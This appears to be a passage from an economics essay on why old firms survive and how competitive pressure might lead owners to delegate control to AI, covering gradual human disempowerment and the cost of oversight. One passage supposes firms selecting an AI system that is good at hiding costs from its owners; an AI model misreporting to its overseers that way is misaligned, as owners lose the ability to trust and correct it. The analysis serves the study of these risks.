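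The best-known international figures on very old companies come from a 2008 Bank of Korea survey of 41 countries. According to Troywiki's *Oldest companies*, a copy of a Wikipedia list, the survey found 5,586 companies more than 200 years old, including 3,146 in Japan and 837 in Germany. A later count by Teikoku Databank includes only 1,813 Japanese firms that old. Founding dates from the 18th century are often hard to verify, so neither count is very reliable.

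### How many old firms luck would produce

Taipei Times (2015) traces the long lives of Japanese firms partly to the country's centuries of isolation, which encouraged a culture of loyalty and continuity. Before looking for such causes, we should work out how many old firms there would be without any. If a million firms all face the same exit rate every year, this many are left:

| Exit rate per year | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years |
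|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 366,000 | 134,000 | 49,000 |
| 2% | 133,000 | 17,600 | 2,300 |
| 3% | 47,600 | 2,300 | 108 |
| 4% | 16,900 | 285 | 5 |

If a million equally well-run firms each had a 2% chance of closing every year, about 2,300 would survive 300 years by chance. At 4%, only about five would. Nobody knows how many firms Japan had in 1725 or how often they closed, so the 889 firms over 300 years old in Teikoku Databank's count could be far more or far fewer than luck would produce.

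The ages of the surviving firms are more informative. If all firms had the same exit rate and the number of foundings were steady, the same share of firms would survive each extra century. But only 4% of the firms over 100 years old are over 200, while 49% of those over 200 are over 300. A surge in foundings explains part of the difference, since more than 90% of the firms over 100 date from after 1868, when Japan began to industrialise. The 49% still implies an exit rate of only about 0.7% a year among the oldest firms.

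Such a low rate could reflect some special quality of these firms, but it could also come from differences in risk that existed from the start, or from luck alone, as in Levinthal's random walk.

Most century-old firms are small and unlisted, but so are nearly all firms, so this is not evidence for the popular explanations that firms last longer if they stay small and avoid outside shareholders. According to Troywiki, 89% of century-old companies employ fewer than 300 people. Only 1.6% of the century-old firms in the 2010 count were listed on a stock exchange, but they were still about five times as likely to be listed as other firms. Funabashi's *Businesses Made in Nippon* puts the number of Japanese businesses at about 1.24 million, and only some 3,600 of them, or 0.3%, were listed around 2010. Nomura (2025) also counts 182 companies founded before 1925 among the 1,698 in Japan's TOPIX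 share index, or 11%, whereas companies that old make up 3% of all Japanese firms. Size probably explains much of this, but the figures don't support the idea that outside shareholders shorten a firm's life.

### What outside shareholders change

Outside shareholders make it harder for an owner to pursue aims other than profit. Suppose a firm could earn ¥100 million a year but earns ¥60 million because its owners keep an old workshop open. If investors expect a return of 5%, the firm is worth ¥1.2 billion as it is and ¥2 billion without the workshop. A buyer can offer ¥1.5 billion, close the workshop and gain ¥500 million. Scattered shareholders will probably accept, but a family that owns all the shares can refuse if it is willing to give up the ¥300 million premium.

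Even very old companies change hands this way. VnExpress' *Các công ty 100 tuổi của Nhật Bản biến mất* (2026) reports that the private equity fund Integral is buying Kadoya, a sesame oil maker founded in 1858, and taking it off the stock market after more than two decades. Kadoya will probably go on making sesame oil, but Integral has to earn a return for its investors.

### Owned property, low debt and small markets

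Shigeto Nagai, an economist at Oxford Economics, attributes the long success of Japan's old firms to family owners who take a long view, have close ties to their communities and live within their means. He adds that capital built up over many years has given them sound finances.

A firm that owns its building can survive on lower earnings because it pays no rent. Suppose two inns each take in ¥100 million a year and spend ¥95 million on staff, food and repairs. One rents its building for ¥10 million a year, loses ¥5 million a year and closes. The other owns an identical building and has ¥5 million left. Its owner could earn ¥10 million a year by letting the building instead, so he gives up ¥5 million a year by running the inn, but he doesn't have to pay that money to anyone. If he had borrowed ¥200 million against the building at 3%, he would owe ¥6 million a year in interest and lose ¥1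 million a year.

Kongō Gumi got into this kind of trouble after borrowing to invest in property during the 1980s boom. Its debts remained after prices collapsed. Debt is becoming more expensive for other Japanese firms too. After the central bank raised its rate to about 1.25% in September 2026, Teikoku Databank estimated that a further quarter-point rise in lending rates would reduce the average firm's profits by 1.9%, as 潘 reports. A firm without loans would not pay the extra interest directly.

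Owning its building no longer helps a firm survive once its sales fail to cover wages and materials. Sube Shoten, which had made tofu since 1877, stopped production in May 2026 because its margins were thin and its ingredients had become much more expensive.

A firm can also last because its market is too small to attract a competitor. Kikkawa has sold processed salmon in the town of Murakami since 1626. Suppose a shop like this earns ¥20 million a year, and a newcomer would have to spend ¥300 million to match its premises and reputation. If the newcomer took half the market, it would earn ¥10 million a year, a return of 3.3%, which would deter most investors. The shop's owner can therefore spend part of the ¥20 million on aims other than profit with little risk of losing her customers to a competitor. This fits the evidence from American plants, where strong demand protected a plant much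 better than efficiency did. But small markets can disappear, and Nagai lists Japan's shrinking domestic market among the main threats to its old firms.

### Heirs, born and adopted

Funabashi notes that most of Japan's century-old firms are family firms that have stayed within one clan. Such a firm needs a willing and competent successor in every generation, or about twelve over 300 years. If each handover has an 80% chance of success, only 7% of families get through all twelve. If the chance is 95%, 54% do.

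Family succession can also be expensive when it succeeds. Morten Bennedsen, Kasper Meisner Nielsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2007) studied more than 5,000 changes of chief executive in Danish companies. A simple comparison of family and outside successors would mislead, because families may be more willing to appoint a relative when the business is doing well, or when nobody else wants the job. They therefore used the sex of the departing chief's first child, which is a matter of chance. Families kept the job in 39% of cases if the first child was a boy and in about 29% if it was a girl. The researchers assumed that this was the only way in which the child's sex affected profits. On that assumption, any difference in profits between the two groups of companies comes from the extra ten or so family successions per hundred:

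effect of a family successor = difference in average profitability / difference in the share of family successions

Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that appointing a family member rather than an outsider to run the company reduced operating profit by at least four percentage points of assets. A company that would have earned 8% on its assets under an outsider would therefore earn 4% or less under an heir. The loss was particularly large in fast-growing industries and those with highly skilled workers. The estimate applies to families whose choice of successor depended on having a son, so it may overstate the loss for families with an unusually capable heir.

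Japanese families can reduce this cost by adopting an adult, often a talented manager who marries a daughter, and making him the heir. Vikas Mehrotra, Randall Morck and colleagues (2013) examined nearly all the companies listed in Japan after the war. Firms run by adopted heirs performed better than those run by biological sons, and about as well as those still run by their founders. Both kinds of heir did better than managers of non-family firms. Adoption lets a family pass over an incompetent son, and the risk of being passed over gives sons a reason to work. But these companies were all large enough to be listed, and a small family business has less to offer a talented outsider.

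Adoption has not prevented a shortage of successors. Ziegler (2026), in *Immer mehr Unternehmen in Japan stehen ohne Nachfolger da*, reports that a record 62.64% of Japanese firms have no successor. In the six months to September 2026, 263 bankruptcies were linked to this problem, 23% more than a year earlier. These owners are leaving for a reason that may have little to do with their firms' productivity.

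### Accepting a lower return

Many owners never intended to maximise profit. Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley (2011) analysed a survey of Americans who were starting businesses. About half gave a reason other than money, such as being their own boss or having flexible hours. About three-quarters wanted a business they could manage themselves or with a few key employees, rather than one that grew as large as possible. Most planned to offer an existing service to existing customers.

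An owner's preference for independence can keep a business open. A woman who could earn $80,000 as an employee but takes $60,000 from her own shop gives up $20,000 a year to be independent. A chain that opened a branch next door would have to pay its manager $80,000, so it could lose money at prices that still earn her $60,000. Barton Hamilton estimated in 2000 that the median self-employed American earned 35% less after ten years in business than he would have earned in a job. Owners may be giving up a lot of income, although self-employed people tend to understate what they earn.

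Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen (2002) found a similar sacrifice in returns on capital. Owners of private businesses usually had most of their private investments in a single firm. Because this was risky, they should have demanded a much higher return than the stock market's, but private firms as a group earned no more. The owners may have knowingly given up returns because they valued their independence, or they may have overestimated their chances of success. The result also depends on the period. Katya Kartashova (2014) repeated the calculation with later data and found that private firms earned more than listed ones after the share boom of the 1990s.

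If enough owners accept low returns, those who want higher returns may leave. Suppose outside investors need 6% and hobby winemakers are content with 3%. If new hobbyists keep arriving, they will expand production until prices fall and everyone earns about 3%. The investors then stay out, and the surviving owners are those who care least about profit. In 2002, Fiona Scott Morton and Joel Podolny found signs of this among Californian wineries, where owners who cared mainly about profit tended to avoid the high-quality end of the market.

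### Companies owned by foundations

A foundation needs neither an heir nor a buyer. In Denmark, charitable foundations control several of the largest companies. J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of the drug company's shares but has about three-quarters of the votes. Nobody at such a foundation becomes rich if the company does well, so economists might expect it to neglect the business.

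Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations had less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. Earlier research by Thomsen and Caspar Rose had found that listed foundation-owned companies performed about as well as others. Some of the survival advantage probably existed before the foundations did, because a founder is unlikely to set up a foundation to own a failing company.

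A foundation can pursue a charitable aim without making the company it controls less competitive. Novo Nordisk pays dividends to all its shareholders, and the foundation gives away its part. A pension fund with the same shares would receive the same amount and pay it to pensioners. Foundations can also be demanding owners. In 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in obesity drugs, the foundation had most of the board replaced, and its own chairman became the company's chairman.

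This arrangement slows access to new capital. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter long required it to own at least 51% of the company, so Carlsberg could issue new shares only if the foundation bought about half of them. In 2007 the foundation lowered the minimum to 25% while keeping a majority of the votes, and the next year Carlsberg sold many new shares to help pay for its part of the brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

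### Surviving and keeping one's share

A firm can survive for centuries and still become unimportant. Take an owner who earns 6% on capital, spends half of it on other things and reinvests the other 3%. A rival of the same size also earns 6% but reinvests everything. The time until the owner's firm is half the size of the rival is

ln 2 / (ln 1.06 − ln 1.03) = 24 years

After a century, the owner's firm is 19 times its original size, but it has only 5% of the two firms' combined capital. Nothing has gone wrong with it, and its owner may be perfectly satisfied. The gap is much smaller if she gives up less:

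| Spent outside the firm, out of a 6% return | Years until it is half the rival's size | Share of combined capital after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 147 | 44% |
| 1 point | 73 | 38% |
| 3 points | 24 | 19% |
| 6 points | 12 | 5% |

Unlike the rival in this example, most profit-maximising owners take money out of their firms. An owner who withdraws 3% to build a library falls behind no faster than one who withdraws 3% to buy shares in another company. A rival may also run out of customers, or its next factory may earn less than its last. Among Italian and French manufacturers, higher profits led to hardly any extra growth. A decline over 24 years is therefore close to the fastest that this difference in reinvestment can cause.

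It takes even longer if rivals who reinvest everything are rare at first. If they start with 1% of an industry's capital and everyone else reinvests 3%, they need 160 years to hold half of it.

### What different aims cost

Giving away dividends costs the firm less than the other aims do, provided that the owner takes out no more than other shareholders would. Family control costs little when the family appoints good managers, but the Danish estimate suggests that insisting on a relative to run the company can halve its profits. An owner who values independence and a preferred way of working gives up income every year to keep them, and usually keeps them only until she retires or sells.

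Whether an owner can keep pursuing an aim other than profit depends most on the market when the aim raises the cost of every unit sold. Suppose an owner insists on a slower method that adds 2% of sales to costs and cannot charge customers more for it. This takes 8% of profit from a winery with a 25% profit margin and 40% from a tofu maker with a 5% margin. If both would otherwise earn 6% on capital and all firms reinvest their profits, the winery takes about 150 years to fall to half the size of an identical rival that doesn't use the method, and the tofu maker takes about 30. If the price of soybeans then rises enough to wipe out the tofu maker's remaining 3% margin, the tofu maker has to abandon the method, live off its reserves or close.

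## Applying the estimate to owners who use AI

An owner who wants people to approve her firm's decisions is much like the tofu maker with the slower method. She pays for something her customers don't value, and her rivals can save the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will make this preference far more expensive. They say economies serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, such as through strikes and boycotts, and partly because firms and governments need human work. AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes the second reason. Firms can copy it for the cost of the computing, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage. They argue that those who resist the pressure to hand over control "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

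David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, defended the argument in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks it holds even if engineers learn to build AI that faithfully follows its owner's goals. He compares the problem to clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving each producer an obedient AI would not change what the market rewards.

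Much of this argument doesn't depend on selection among firms. Owners who think AI makes better decisions will hand over control willingly, and workers can lose their wages whichever owners survive. Strong selection matters for one premise, that owners who would rather keep people in control will eventually lose their place to others. The premise doesn't specify how long that would take, and it could be five years or five hundred.

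### Owning a firm without running it

People can control a firm by making its daily decisions, or by setting its goals and keeping its profits. If people are slower and make more mistakes than AI, firms where they make the daily decisions are at a competitive disadvantage. It is much less clear why firms whose profits go to people would be at a disadvantage, since an owner can tell an AI to earn as much as possible, never check on it and still collect the dividends. Most shareholders already treat human managers this way. Competition could therefore lead an industry to replace all its managers with AI while its owners stay the same.

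On this view, a few owners of capital would probably become extremely rich while everyone who lives on wages lost influence. That would be bad for most people, but it would leave some humans in control. These owners would have strong selfish reasons to keep their power, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it.

When the interviewer raises the point about profits, Duvenaud answers that ownership is more fragile than it looks. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. He also mentions that English kings went from absolute power to being figureheads, but this is a weaker example because they gave up much of their power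 after a civil war, an execution and the threat of further revolts. The aristocrats' decline is closer to what the studies of firms measure, because they lost their share of the country's wealth when other people's businesses grew faster than their estates.

Duvenaud adds that people who cannot earn wages have nothing to fall back on if they lose their capital, and that AI systems may eventually gain legal rights and own property. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep collecting some small income forever. These risks depend on what courts and governments do, so evidence about competition between firms can neither confirm nor rule them out.

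The economic disagreement is about how much of a competitive disadvantage owners take on by staying in charge. Suppose the owners of one company tell their AI to make it as powerful as possible, and the owners of another company of equal size give the same instruction but insist that people remain in charge. If both AIs are obedient, the second company can make the same investments as the first, so the extra condition puts it at almost no disadvantage. The disadvantage becomes large if nobody can be sure that an AI is obedient, because the second company then has to spend time on testing.

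How much a company loses by testing depends mainly on whether the delay happens once or recurs. Suppose two companies can each grow by 30% a year and testing makes the second start four months late. Its share of their combined capital drops from 50% to 48% and stays there. If it loses another four months of growth to testing every year, its share falls to 5% after 34 years.

### Whether firms evolve at all

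The dispute about whether firms evolve predates current worries about AI. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) used Price's equation to argue that competition and limited resources are not enough for evolution. Incompetent companies go bankrupt, so the ones we see are more competent than they would otherwise be. Similarly, stars that explode soon after they form are rarer in the night sky, but long-lived stars don't pass their longevity on to new ones.

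A company's character depends heavily on its leaders, and a chief executive cannot be copied when the company founds a subsidiary. If companies no longer resemble their ancestors after four generations, they lose the effect of any earlier selection. Genes are copied so accurately that selection can accumulate for millions of generations, yet Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage still takes 768 generations to spread. He concludes that the complex features of companies come mostly from human design, and that bankruptcy adds only a little further selection.

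The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a similar argument in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Corporations vary and the market selects among them, but they can't replicate. A division that becomes independent, for example, may lack whatever made its parent successful. If corporations could replicate, every business today might descend from one superb company of 50 years ago. Bankruptcy is also very crude feedback, because a company makes millions or billions of decisions and gets a single result that doesn't show which of them caused it.

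These arguments fit the plant data, in which less than a third of a difference in physical productivity remained after five years. But a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay points out that one round of selection can matter without producing anything complex. The reader imagines tiny machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit switches them off. If that circuit fails in one machine and its copies inherit the fault, they could multiply without limit.

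Letting AI act without human approval is a simple trait of the same kind. A firm either does it or doesn't, and some firms will probably do it from the start. For these firms to grow from 1% of an industry's capital to 95%, their share has to double between six and seven times, and no firm has to invent anything. Yudkowsky's objection about complex features therefore doesn't apply here, but we should still ask, as he says, how strong the selection is.

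### What AI could change

AI could affect every part of the earlier estimate. Large American firms close so rarely that closures would have to become 100 times as common to raise average productivity by 1% a year, even if the firms that closed were half as productive as the survivors.

Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, gives theoretical reasons to expect changes in both directions. AI may encourage people to start businesses, which would put more pressure on incumbents. But AI systems are expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and they improve as more people use them. These features favour firms that already have good systems and could make markets more concentrated.

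The productivity gap between closing and surviving businesses may also widen from the roughly 2% found among the American plants. If AI made unsupervised firms twice as productive as supervised ones, the difference would be no larger than those already found in many industries. The plant estimates imply that halving a plant's productivity raises its chance of closing within five years from about 20% to between 22% and 24%. If only closures changed the mix of plants, supervised plants would take 270 to 420 years to fall from half of all plants to 5%.

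The danger is probably greater for an owner who chooses to be half as productive and has no other strength to make up for it. With a profit margin of 5%, she would soon lose money.

The cost of oversight also depends on how much of it the owner wants. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions a day and earns a daily profit of $10,000 before review costs. A reviewer costs $400 a day and can check 50 decisions. Checking every decision takes 20 reviewers and 80% of the profit, while checking only the 50 most important takes one reviewer and 4%. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and on too large and complex a scale for people to oversee. If the firm made a million decisions a day, one reviewer could check only one in 20,000, and the owner could easily miss a harmful pattern in the rest.

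AI seems most likely to strengthen selection through growth, which was weak among Italian and French manufacturers and has weakened in the United States. A firm that can expand by renting more computing power doesn't have to find and train staff, so it could turn an advantage into growth much sooner. It would still have to win customers, which can take many years.

Inheritance could also become much stronger. Gwern contrasts corporations with software, which performs as well after copying as before. If software made most of a firm's decisions, the firm could run its second branch exactly like its first. But any lead over rivals may not last long, because they may soon be able to download equally good software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months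 behind the best closed ones.

An owner can stop requiring human approval in a day, but bringing it back may be harder because it requires people who understand the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills for tasks those firms think AI will soon do. A firm that has gone a decade without human supervisors might have nobody left who could do the job.

Selection can also happen among the AI systems inside a firm. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends Price's equation with separate terms for selection between groups such as firms, among the people in each group and among its AI systems, as well as terms for how people and AI affect each other. The equation doesn't specify how large these terms are. A company might replace its AI system several times a year while its owner stays the same. If the company always keeps the system with the highest recorded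 profit, it may end up with one that is good at hiding costs, even if no company in the industry has closed.

The protections that let some owners survive without maximising profit would still work at first. A family with all the shares and no debt can refuse to sell, and a government with a stake in an AI company may be reluctant to let it fail. If a law required human approval throughout an industry, firms that kept it would no longer be at a cost disadvantage to domestic rivals, though foreign competitors might still undercut them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such laws would last, because companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

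### How long displacement would take

Suppose owners who refuse to delegate to AI start with half of all capital, and the rest belongs to owners who do delegate. If the delegating owners' capital always grows faster by the same amount, the time until the others hold only 5% is

years = ln 19 / growth gap

The number 19 is the final ratio of 95% to 5%. The growth gap is the difference between the two groups' continuously compounded yearly growth rates, written as a decimal, so a gap of 5 percentage points is 0.05.

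| Growth gap | Years until they hold 25% | Years until they hold 5% | Years until they hold 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 110 | 294 | 460 |
| 5 points | 22 | 59 | 92 |
| 20 points | 5.5 | 15 | 23 |

Displacement takes longer if delegation is rare at first. Delegating owners who start with 1% of capital need 460 years to reach half if the gap is 1 point, 92 years if it is 5 points and 23 years if it is 20 points.

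A gap of 20 points would be extraordinary by past standards. Even if one owner spends a 6% return entirely outside the firm and a rival reinvests all of the same return, the first owner falls behind by only 6 points a year. For the gap to reach 20 points, AI would have to raise returns enormously, or investors would have to keep putting new money into the firms that delegate. Both could happen for a few years. But the calculation assumes a constant gap, and the gap would tend to narrow as other firms copied the ones that delegate.

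Owners who refuse to delegate can fall to 5% of all capital and still end up richer, if total capital grows fast enough. At a gap of 20 points, the fall takes 15 years. If total capital grows by 2% a year over that period, these owners lose 87% of what they started with. If it grows by 20% a year, their capital almost doubles.

Kulveit and colleagues call the second outcome relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but lose influence over the economy. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period before AI and people have to compete for something scarce, such as land or energy. A family whose wealth doubled could still be unable to afford its home if land prices rose tenfold.

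### Turnover among firms and among AI models

Official US data do not suggest that markets as a whole have started to select among firms much more strongly. If AI were already moving business quickly from some firms to others, we would expect job reallocation to rise, but it is slightly lower than in 2016. AI could still be having this effect in a few industries without visibly changing the total. Many firms also may not yet have given AI much authority.

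The shrinking size of new establishments is weak evidence that AI lets founders start with fewer staff, because it could also reflect the growing number of small employers who provide care for elderly and disabled people.

The market for AI models changes much faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports which models have had the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The leader has since changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks. If models lost the lead at a constant rate, with a half-life of seven weeks, fewer than one in 100 would keep it for a year.

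This turnover is a poor guide to how long companies last. A developer that replaces its own leading model with a better one has adapted, and a developer that loses the lead can win it back. OpenAI regained it with o1, which led for just over three months. The group of contenders also seems small. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States, and that Chinese models were between four and 14 months behind. Companies also lose their places on stock indices and the *Fortune* list far more often than they fail, though the difference is less extreme there.

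Fast turnover among models puts pressure on developers' safety policies. If a model normally leads for seven weeks, a developer that holds back a leading model for two months of extra testing may fall behind a rival before releasing it. The developer could then lose customers and investors, even if it is in no danger of closing.

### Giving in to competition without closing

Companies can usually change their policies before competition ruins them. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company survived, so a count of exits would miss this change.

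Oversight could therefore disappear much faster than the owners who prefer it. Suppose every firm requires human approval at first, and each year 5% of the firms still requiring it give it up. After about 14 years, only half would still require it, even if no firm closed or changed hands. Some owners may regret the decision, and if 1% of the firms that had given up human approval restored it each year, the share requiring it would never fall below a sixth. It therefore matters whether firms keep people who are able to take over again.

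Owners who all prefer oversight could agree to keep it, or ask for a law that binds everyone. This should be easier when only a few companies and governments control the most advanced AI, and advisers that forecast well could help them see the danger in time. Duvenaud considers such advice the biggest reason for hope but doubts it will be enough. He points out that many people could see the First World War coming, and that some of their efforts to prevent it made it more likely.
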